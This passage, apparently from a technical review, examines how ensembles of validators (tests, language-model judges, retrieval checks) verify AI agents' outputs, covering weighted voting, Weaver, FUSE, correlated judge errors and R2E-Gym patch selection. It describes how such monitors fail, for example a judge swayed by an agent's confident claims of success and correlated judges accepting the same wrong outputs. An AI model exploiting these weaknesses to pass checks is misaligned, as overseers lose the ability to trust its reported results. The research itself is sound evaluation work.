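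The order matters more when a quick check makes mistakes, because a correct output that it rejects never reaches the better validators. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of checks that run before an agent acts. An exact check fails only when the action is invalid, so it causes no false rejections. The other kind compares the action with an imperfect reference, and all the false rejections come from these comparisons. For instance, an exact check can establish that the file an agent wants to edit does not exist, but an incomplete list of known functions gives only weak grounds for rejecting a name that isn't on it. An exact check can therefore reject an action by itself, but after a failed comparison it is better to let the agent explain or retry, or to use another validator. An action that passes all these checks may still be a mistake, because they establish only that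 the system can carry it out as written.

In best-of-N selection, one validator can filter the candidates before another ranks the rest. R2E-Gym, a system for software repair, uses a scoring rule of this type. This works well if the filter tests a basic requirement, such as whether a program starts, and the second validator compares quality. But if correct candidates are rare, a filter that often rejects them can leave the second validator with none to choose. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had small language models make 16 attempts at each of several hundred geometry problems. A model asked to judge attempts with a yes or no accepted only about 51% to 65% of the correct ones. If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, such a filter discards it between a third and half of the time.

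A softer method keeps all the attempts and adds up the validator's scores for those with the same answer. Yue and Qu compared this with choosing the single attempt with the highest score. When the correct answer appeared only once among the 16 attempts, adding scores selected it in 4.9% of cases, compared with 14.8% for the single highest score. When it appeared at least three times, adding scores did better, at 75.6% against 67.7%. Adding scores therefore helps when the agent finds the right answer several times, but can miss one that it finds only once.

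An ensemble can also pass one validator's evidence to another. For instance, a language validator that receives the original request and a failed test of the heating program may notice that the test was too strict. But its verdict then depends partly on the test result, so the ensemble should not count the two as separate votes. There is some indirect evidence that program results help language models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let models use the learned checks as tools while solving tasks, which improved their accuracy by up to 17.0 percentage points, but this experiment measured the benefit to the model doing the task rather than to a second validator.

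The last option is to route each output to the most suitable validator. This is straightforward when the type of output determines the choice, as when citations go to a retrieval validator and code goes to an execution validator. Learning a less obvious choice from data is harder. Yue and Qu trained a router to choose among forms of input for solving different types of geometry problem. Choosing the best form for each type would have given 63.5% accuracy on the easier problems. The learned router reached at most 61.5%, slightly below the 61.6% from always using the best single form. This illustrates how a router's mistakes can cancel the benefit of having several options, although the experiment did not involve choosing validators.

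### Weighting validators by their reliability

A majority vote gives a nearly perfect test and a mediocre language model the same weight. Bayes' rule gives a better weighting if their error rates are known. The rule is easiest to express with odds, the chance that an output is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. In the example, the odds before any check are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

Each verdict multiplies the odds that the output is correct by the ratio of that verdict's probability for a correct output to its probability for a wrong one. An acceptance multiplies the odds by t / f = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t) / (1 − f) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8. Because the errors are independent, the ensemble can multiply the ratios from different validators. Two acceptances give odds of 1.5 × 4.5² = 30.4, or a probability of 96.8%, which matches the table. One acceptance and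 one rejection give odds of 0.84, or 45.8%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

log odds after the verdicts = log(p / (1 − p)) + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m.

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct. The weight w_i is log(t_i / f_i) if validator i accepts the output and log((1 − t_i) / (1 − f_i)) if it rejects it. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) cites the classical result that such weights are optimal when the voters' errors are independent. In the simplest version, a validator is right with the same probability a on correct and wrong outputs, and its vote has weight log(a / (1 − a)).

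Suppose a set of tests accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, while two language validators each accept 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. If the tests reject a program and both validators accept it, a majority vote would accept the program. A vote weighted by these rates starts from the prior odds that the program is correct, here 1.5, divides them by 19 for the rejection, and doubles them for each acceptance. The resulting odds are 1.5 × 4 / 19 = 0.32, or a 24% chance that the program is correct.

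The ensemble still needs a threshold for accepting an output. With the three equal validators from the example, an output has a 79% chance of being correct if two accept it and one rejects it, and a 99.3% chance if all three accept it. A 50% threshold therefore amounts to majority rule, while a 90% threshold requires all three to accept. The 90% threshold is appropriate if a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection.

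### When a validator gives no verdict

Many validators don't apply to every output. A retrieval validator has nothing to check if the output makes no claims about the outside world, and an execution validator can't test a travel report because there is no code to run. A validator may also apply but reach no verdict, for example because its search found no relevant page.

One simple approach is to count only the validators that vote. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, asked GPT-5.4 to write many small programs that check room layouts and posters against a description. Each program returns true, false or abstain, and the majority rule ignores abstentions. A single unreliable vote can therefore decide the outcome when all other validators abstain, so it may be sensible to require a minimum number of votes.

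The weighted vote can treat an abstention as evidence. It multiplies the odds that the output is correct by the probability of abstaining on a correct output, divided by the probability of abstaining on a wrong one. If a validator abstains equally often on both, this factor is 1 and the abstention changes nothing. But if an execution validator abstains when it cannot start a program, and this happens with 2% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, an abstention divides the odds by 5.

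A rule that requires every validator to pass an output should count only the validators that apply to it. If an outage stops one of those checks from running, the decision should stay open until the check has run. Otherwise the ensemble makes the same error as the benchmark programs that Yin and colleagues found counting skipped tests as passes.

### Weaver: estimating weights with few labels

The weighted vote requires each validator's error rates, but measuring them directly takes many outputs with known labels. Weaver estimates them mainly from how often the validators agree. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) tested Weaver with 33 validators. Some were language models that answered yes or no, and the others were reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. Since all 33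 are language validators, Weaver is a same-kind panel, and the test provides no evidence about mixing different kinds of validator.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver selected one. Weaver first converts all the scores to a common scale and turns each into an acceptance or a rejection. It also removes members that give nearly the same verdict on every answer. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are correct and to set the thresholds.

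The next step is to estimate the error rates from agreement. Consider the three validators from the earlier example, but suppose nobody knows their error rates. Each accepts 62% of outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, two of them would both accept 0.62² = 38.4% of outputs, but in fact they both accept 50.2%. If their errors are independent, the difference of 11.8 percentage points can arise only because both respond to whether the output is correct. With d_i = t_i − f_i, the relationship is

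P(i and j both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = p(1 − p) d_i d_j.

Three validators form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown values of d. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and each difference is 0.1176, so each d is 0.7. The overall acceptance rate of 62% equals f + pd, so f is 0.2 and t is 0.9, which are the correct values. The equations also hold if every d is −0.7, so the method must also assume that most validators are better than chance. Weaver has far more pairs than it needs and searches for the error rates that best fit all of them. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct and selects the most probable answer.

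*A Jury, Not an Electorate* traces the idea of learning validators' reliability from their agreement to a method Dawid and Skene developed in 1979. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes validators err independently. If two validators accept the same wrong answers, the calculation treats some of their shared error as accuracy and then counts the same evidence twice. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes lower weights for validators whose verdicts repeat those of other validators or that behave like the model under evaluation.

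On four sets of questions covering mathematics, science and other academic subjects, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average. A majority vote, which takes the most common of the 100 answers, reached 72.2%. Averaging the scores of the ten reward models ranked highest on a public leaderboard gave 69.1%.

That last comparison exaggerates the benefit of weighting because the leaderboard is a poor guide to which models suit these questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same members, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Weaver also didn't always beat the best single member. On MATH-500, the best reward model chose correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Weaver.

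In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver on the same data and several new tests. Their method, FUSE, uses no labels and adjusts the validators' thresholds to make the independence assumption less inaccurate. The following table gives the percentage of questions for which each method selected a correct answer. In the first six rows, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote the answers. The best single validator is the one that judged individual answers most accurately according to the true labels.

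| Questions | Plain averaging | Best single validator | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 60.1 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 57.6 | 50.8 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 92.4 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| MMLU Pro (harder version) | 87.0 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Mixture of the five sets | 79.4 | Not given | 78.3 | 81.8 |
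| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 51.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| Mathematical Olympiad problems | 63.8 | 59.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

Weaver beat both plain averaging and the best single validator on all five original sets, but did worse than plain averaging on all three of the other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did slightly worse than picking an answer at random, which succeeded 52.1% of the time. For the Olympiad problems, Lee and colleagues report that the nine validators were about equally good and their errors nearly independent. Equal weights were therefore close to ideal, and estimating unequal weights could mainly add error.

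Lee and colleagues also tried an older weighting method that relies more on independence, and it did worse than plain averaging in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE beat the best single validator in 9 of the same 10. This is good evidence that a panel of language validators can outperform its best member, but the advantage depends on how well the weights suit the questions.

Running 33 models on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore distilled Weaver by training one small model, with about 400 million parameters, to reproduce its probabilities. They report in one part of the paper that the small model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, and in another part that it kept 98.2%. They also report that it reduced the computation for validation by up to 99.97%.

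However, the small model needs many examples of the task. The main result came from training it on 80% of the questions in a set and testing it on the other 20%. When trained on only 5% of the GPQA Diamond questions, it reached 42.6%, about the same as taking the first answer without validation. Lee and colleagues add that a fixed small model may work poorly when the questions change.

### Why weak members can lower accuracy

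Yue and Qu got a much less favourable result in their geometry study. They trained nine validators, three from each of three language model families, to judge whether an attempt had the correct final answer, and then trained another model to combine their judgements. On 81 problems, the combination selected the correct answer 52.26% of the time, compared with 59.26% for the best single validator. They attribute the lower accuracy to weak validators that weakened the signal from the strong ones, and to having too few problems to train the combining model.

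The gap is only about six of the 81 problems, and Yue and Qu had already used all 81 in earlier experiments. The single validator's score is probably also somewhat too high if they chose the best validator using these same problems. A simpler combination of three validators from one family beat the best single validator by only 1.23 points, or one problem. As with Weaver, all the members were language validators.

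Both of Yue and Qu's explanations are plausible on general grounds. The simplest way weak validators can lower accuracy is by having equal votes. Suppose one validator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 81.6% of the time, because the two weak validators often outvote the strong one. The correct weights are about 2.94 for the strong validator and 0.41 for each weak one. With these weights, the strong validator always decides the result, so the combined verdict is right 95% of the time. When errors are independent and error rates are known exactly, adding a validator to a correctly weighted vote can't reduce the expected accuracy, but it may not improve it.

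In practice, the error rates must be estimated, and small samples give poor estimates. A validator that is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of judging at least 8 of 10 labelled outputs correctly. Among nine such validators with independent errors, the chance that at least one does this well is 81%. The ensemble would then weight that validator as if it were a good one. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned the weights directly with standard statistical methods, accuracy was 20.1% lower on average with labels for 1% of the questions than with labels for all of them.

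Estimating weights from agreement between validators needs fewer labels, but weak validators can still distort the estimates. A validator that accepts almost everything adds noise to the calculation and hardly any information about which outputs are correct. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed validators that almost always accepted or almost always rejected, Weaver's average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

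Removing members with extreme voting patterns is not always enough. In the layout study, Weaver failed with this filter alone, probably in part because most layouts were wrong and some programs rejected the few good ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each program on about ten labelled layouts. They kept a program if either its acceptances or its rejections were very reliable, or if it found most good layouts without accepting too many bad ones. With this stricter selection, Weaver generally outperformed a majority vote, a learned weighting based only on the labels, and the single program that did best on the labelled layouts. All the members were again of one kind, execution validators.

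## Why shared errors weaken an ensemble

If two validators tend to err on the same outputs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for adding votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, that each member is right with the same probability, and that the members err independently. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as members are added, approaching 100%. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. If the probability is below one half, adding members makes the majority less accurate. When nine members are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 26.7% of the time.

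Validators are independent when their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts. Accurate validators can be independent and still agree often, because they are usually right.

Validators can violate this condition even if they never interact, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose nine validators are each right 95% of the time on the easy half of the outputs and 45% of the time on the hard half, so each averages 70%. The majority is almost always right on the easy outputs but is right only 37.9% of the time on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 68.9%, slightly below a single validator's.

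### What correlation does to a pair of validators

Two of the validators from the earlier example, which each accept 20% of wrong outputs, together accept only 4% if both must pass an output and their errors are independent. If f is each validator's false acceptance rate and r is their error correlation on wrong outputs, the rate for the pair is

f² + r f(1 − f).

The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both validators accept exactly the same wrong outputs. With r = 0.4, the pair accepts 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4% of wrong outputs. That is about 42 of 400 wrong outputs, compared with 16 if the errors were independent. The second validator catches 48% of the mistakes the first one passes, down from 80% under independence.

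A correlation of 0.4 on correct outputs would have a milder, partly helpful effect. It would lower the pair's false rejection rate from 19% to 15.4%, because the two validators would more often reject the same good work. In general, correlation makes a pair behave more like one validator, and at r = 1 the second verdict adds no information.

Correlation can also be negative. At r = −0.25, the formula gives a false acceptance rate of zero, the ideal for a mixed ensemble, because each validator catches everything the other misses.

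### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, a formula from survey research converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. With k validators whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If k validators make independent errors, each with variance v, the average of their errors has variance v / k. A mean correlation of r between the errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, so the average varies as much as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent validators. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

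The effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the example with easy and hard outputs, the nine validators have an error correlation of about 0.30 and therefore 2.7 effective votes, but their majority is less accurate than any one of them.

### Nine judges against their best member

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in a same-kind panel of nine language models. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

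All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

The panel also failed to improve on its best member. It scored 0.2 percentage points higher on MNLI, a difference of only two pairs, but 6.5 points lower on SNLI, 2.5 lower on AlphaNLI and 2.8 lower on RewardBench. Kohli identified the best judge from the same labels used for scoring, which slightly overstates that judge's accuracy. However, a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is too large to come from picking the luckiest of nine judges.

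Better weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which like Weaver assumes independent errors, lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four sets, the best result from these two methods closed about 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. A third method, which used the measured correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

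FUSE usually beat its best single validator, but it only had to rank a correct answer first among many candidates, whereas Kohli's panel had to classify every item.

Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation. It averaged 0.389 for pairs from different developers and about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the panel's mean correlation to 0.456.

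The three sentence sets probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, because people disagree about many of the items. The models overused "contradiction", which could be either a shared mistake or a shared, stricter reading of the question. But the correlation was 0.440 on RewardBench, which has definite answers.

### More accurate judges share more of their errors

Kohli's judges are no longer among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones on pairs of responses, again with language validators only. Their main panel had five small open-weight models, each with two sets of instructions. These ten judges had a mean error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their error correlation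 was 0.56 and the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A mixture of six frontier and five open-weight models had 3.8 effective votes, more than any other panel tested. However, its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On 300 harder pairs about safety, the mixture was right on 71.3% and the three frontier models on 68.0%. Individually, those three models averaged 71% on the harder pairs, so their majority vote was less accurate than their average member.

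A mean correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on response pairs where judges that tend to favour a response for its position already supported the losing side. When they had reversed 20% of all labels, the majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs. Yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The mean can fall because it also includes correlations between judges inside the group and judges outside it, who disagree where the group fails.

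An earlier and much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same link between accuracy and shared errors. It compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the team accounted for shared developers. A second set of 349 models showed the same pattern.

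This measure differs from the error correlation r, which depends only on whether two validators err on the same outputs. It is especially relevant to errors that a validator shares with the agent. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overrated the less accurate ones, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Such errors raise the false acceptance rate even when there is only one validator.

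### Why some panels still do well

A panel whose errors are correlated can be useful when its members solve the problem themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the same problem without seeing the candidates, and the system chose the candidate whose answer most of them shared. On 674 olympiad problems, this method selected a correct answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for choosing the most common answer among the 12 candidates and 62.2% for using Qwen's own scores. The panel also matched or beat four trained reward models on all four sets where Liu tested them, though its leads over the strongest were small enough to be due to chance.

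The error correlation between models from different developers averaged 0.47 in this study, higher than in Kohli's main test. The panel worked anyway because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose five independent solvers are each right 40% of the time and never give the same wrong answer. The correct answer wins whenever at least two of them reach it, which happens 66.3% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are identical, so at least three solvers would have to be right, which happens only 31.7% of the time. The same applies to validators that return "pass" or "fail".

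An ensemble's advantage shrinks when its models make the same mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. On the science questions in GPQA, they did so for 3.0%, or six questions. Liu attributed two of these six to faulty grading and the other four to shared conventions or assumptions. In one case, every model gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

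Liu mostly compared the panel with repeated attempts by one model and with other selection methods, which is an easier test than comparing it with its best member. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. On a set of programming problems, Liu grouped the models' programs by their outputs on test inputs and chose one from the largest group. This method scored 90.9%, while the best single model scored 93.3%.

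*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports a panel that beat every member even though the members' errors were heavily correlated. Seven language models, each with three sets of instructions, served as 21 judges and checked 12,726 product descriptions. Each judge decided whether a description supported a claimed attribute, such as the colour silver, contradicted it or left it open. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge.

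However, the reference labels favour the panel. The products were synthetic, so each came with an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without expert review whenever the majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of the products. The panel was therefore automatically scored as right on those products, and any member that disagreed was scored as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. From this sample, the team estimated that about 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy by about 2 points and could raise the best judge's, so the true lead is probably smaller than 3 points. The lead would disappear if the best judge had been right on roughly half to three quarters of the mislabelled products.

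The following table collects the comparisons with a best single member. All the panels consist of language models, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
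| Kohli | Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Kohli | Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Liu | Writing programs | Not given | Not given | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product attributes | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2 | 92.1 |

None of these tasks involved judging an agent's work, where errors may overlap less. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three frontier models checked agents' work against lists of criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks. These figures are encouraging but hard to convert into a correlation. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors either judge makes, two judges that each err independently on 20% of the criteria would overlap by 11%. The judges also differed in strictness.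 A strict judge's errors are mostly rejections of good work and a lenient judge's are mostly acceptances of bad work, so they fall on different outputs. Two lenient judges could still accept many of the same wrong outputs.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a system runs every version and takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently by having 27 programmers at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds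 of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests, written in three programming languages with models from several developers. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometric mistake. They computed the circle passing through three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle enclosing them that the task called for.

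Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three that voted failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one program but left many of the shared ones. It could not improve on the best programs, because 27 of the 48 never failed.

The pattern also holds on a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Taking the majority output of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

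Both studies concern programs that do a task, but validation programs are also written from a specification. If several models write tests for the same request, their tests may well share mistakes.

### Does mixing kinds of validator reduce shared errors?

In theory, using different kinds of validators should reduce shared errors, because they can receive different evidence. Suppose half of the wrong heating programs use the wrong boiler limit and the other half crash. A retrieval validator accepts 10% of the programs with the wrong limit and all those that crash, while an execution validator accepts all the programs with the wrong limit and 10% of those that crash. Each accepts 55% of wrong programs. If their errors were independent, about 30% would pass both, but only 10% do, so their error correlation is −0.82.

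A shared misunderstanding limits this benefit. Suppose the agent misread the request in a fifth of the wrong programs, and both validators accept all of these. If the rest divide equally between wrong limits and crashes as before, 28% of wrong programs now pass both validators. The correlation is still −0.56, but adding validators that rely on the same misreading cannot reduce the false acceptance rate below 20%.

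No published study seems to have measured error correlation between different kinds of validators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the overlap directly. It points out that an agent and its judge can rely on the same outdated source, while tests, source checks and policy checks cover different requirements.

Two other findings suggest that different evidence could help. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that look for made-up citations, two language models missed the same 30 fabricated entries. The paper suggests that these may need a different kind of check, such as a database look-up. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A validator that reads this evidence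 could catch many failures, but the study did not test one.

The benefit of combining validators may be much smaller when one model operates several of them. Suppose the same model reads the request for the heating program, writes the tests, chooses the search terms and interprets the results. If it misreads "heating from 8 am" as the boiler's starting time, its tests may reject a correct program that starts the boiler earlier. If it mistakes the boiler for a similar one, it will search for the wrong manual and put the wrong limit in its tests. It can also misread a correct result, for example by blaming a failed test on the test software.

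Evidence for such shared causes comes mainly from code. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that language models' errors cluster tightly and vary much less than human errors, and that tests written by models tend to miss human-like errors, such as numbers that grow too large for the computer's format. This is less worrying for agents, because their own errors are likely to resemble those that the tests target. A wrong assumption that affects both the output and the tests is more dangerous, as in the faulty self-tests that Yin and colleagues found.

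Researchers could measure the correlation directly and fairly easily by running each validator on the same labeled outputs, then comparing the share of wrong outputs that both accept with the product of their separate false acceptance rates. They would need many wrong outputs. With only 100, both validators in the earlier example would accept about four if their errors were independent and about ten if the correlation were 0.4. Researchers would also need to vary the model behind each validator, because otherwise a low correlation could come from using two models rather than two kinds of check.

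## Tests combined with learned judges in software repair

Software repair offers the most direct comparisons between a mixed ensemble and its members. An agent receives a bug report and a copy of a project's code, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. It usually writes several patches, and an execution validator, a language validator or both select the one to submit.

Most of the studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, checked for quality by people, from Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes the maintainers' tests for the fix, which are hidden from both the agent and the validator.

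Combining execution results with learned judges predates today's agents. LEVER (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to judge a program from the request, the code and the result of running it. Software repair systems more often use tests and learned judges separately. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common procedure that first discards patches that fail tests, then chooses among the rest by majority vote or with a language model.

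### How R2E-Gym tests and judges patches

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests, a trained judge and the two combined on the same patches. The agent used an open model with 32 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on successful repairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed 34.4% of the bugs with one attempt, and they had it make 26 attempts at each bug.

The execution validator uses two sets of tests. The project's existing tests show whether a patch breaks something that worked before, and the validator keeps only the patches that do best on them. A second trained agent writes new tests for the reported bug. It explores the code and the existing tests, then writes a script of ten tests that cover different inputs, including unusual ones. A patch's score is the number of new tests it passes.

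A good test fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. Most of the generated tests did not do both. Some passed on the original code, so they had not reproduced the bug. Others failed even on the correct fix, mainly because the tests contained errors.

For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones, so many patches tied. The measure is strict because a test that correct patches pass counts as uninformative if even one wrong patch also passes it, though the test may still separate many pairs of patches. For a small share of bugs, up to 10% of the tests were misleading, meaning a wrong patch passed them and every correct patch failed.

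The judge is a language validator with 14 billion parameters. It reads the bug report, the record of the agent's run and the patch, and answers yes or no to whether the agent succeeded. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 runs, half of them successful. The probabilities of the two answers give a score:

judge's score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare. Jain and colleagues say it depends too much on the agent's own commentary. In one run where the judge accepted a wrong patch, the model's attention weights were highest on the agent's claims that it had reproduced the problem and that the fix worked. Advani found that confident wording by customer-service agents had a similar effect.

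The measurements support this only in part. Removing the commentary from the judge's input lowered the share of bugs for which it chose a correct patch from 42.8% to 41.4%, a difference of seven bugs. Removing everything except the patch lowered the share to 37.6%. Most of the record's value therefore came from the agent's commands and their output, which can include the results of tests the agent ran itself. The commentary misled the judge in some cases but helped slightly on average.

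Iyengar reanalysed this judge's scores and found other weaknesses. A random successful run had a 79% chance of scoring higher than a random failed one, but only a 75% chance when both were attempts at the same bug. The judge gave higher scores on easy bugs, which doesn't help to choose between patches for one bug. When the agent made a single attempt and submitted it only if it scored above 0.5, the judge also rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

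### The combined score

The combined rule keeps the n patches with the highest judge's scores and discards the rest. Among those it keeps, it removes any that do worse than the others on the project's existing tests. It then calculates

combined score = number of new tests passed + judge's score,

and submits the patch with the highest total.

Suppose the heating program crashes when a room sensor returns no reading, and an agent proposes three patches. Patch A handles a sensor that fails at start-up but not one that fails later, although the agent confidently states in its commentary that the bug is fixed. Patch B correctly ignores the failed sensor and uses the others. Patch C sets the water to 60 °C whenever any sensor fails, even in freezing weather. One of the ten generated tests wrongly requires exactly 60 °C, so patch C passes it and patch B fails.

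| Patch | Judge's score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 6 | 6.90 |
| B (correct) | 0.70 | 8 | 8.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 9 | Discarded |

With n = 2, the rule keeps A and B. Both pass all the existing tests, so the ensemble chooses between them by their totals and submits B. The judge alone would have chosen A, and the tests alone would have chosen C.

If patch A had also passed eight tests, the totals would have been 8.90 for A and 8.70 for B, and the judge's score would have broken the tie in favour of the wrong patch. The judge's score is at most 1, so it can do little more than break ties in this last step. It matters much more in the filtering step. If the judge had given B the lowest score of the three, the rule would have discarded the only correct patch before counting any of the new tests.

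Selecting patches with the tests alone gave a correct patch for 43.7% of the real bugs, and selecting with the judge alone gave one for 42.8%. Combining the two raised this to 51.0%, which is 7.3 percentage points, or about 37 bugs, more than with the tests alone. For 64.4% of the bugs, at least one of the 26 patches was correct, so no selection method could exceed that rate.

Jain and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the ensemble:

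| Version | Correct patch chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Full combination | 51.0 |
| Without discarding the patches that the judge ranks low | 49.8 |
| With new tests from an older method, Agentless, whose test writer does not explore the project | 48.8 |
| With the project's existing tests only | 47.4 |

Without the filter, the judge only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. This version still scores 6.1 points higher than the tests alone, so tie-breaking accounts for most of the gain. The filter adds 1.2 points, probably because it keeps poor patches from ranking higher due to misleading tests.

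The existing tests raise the judge's result from about 43% to 47.4%, more than half of the full improvement over the judge alone. Human developers had already written these tests, so a project with few tests would probably gain less.

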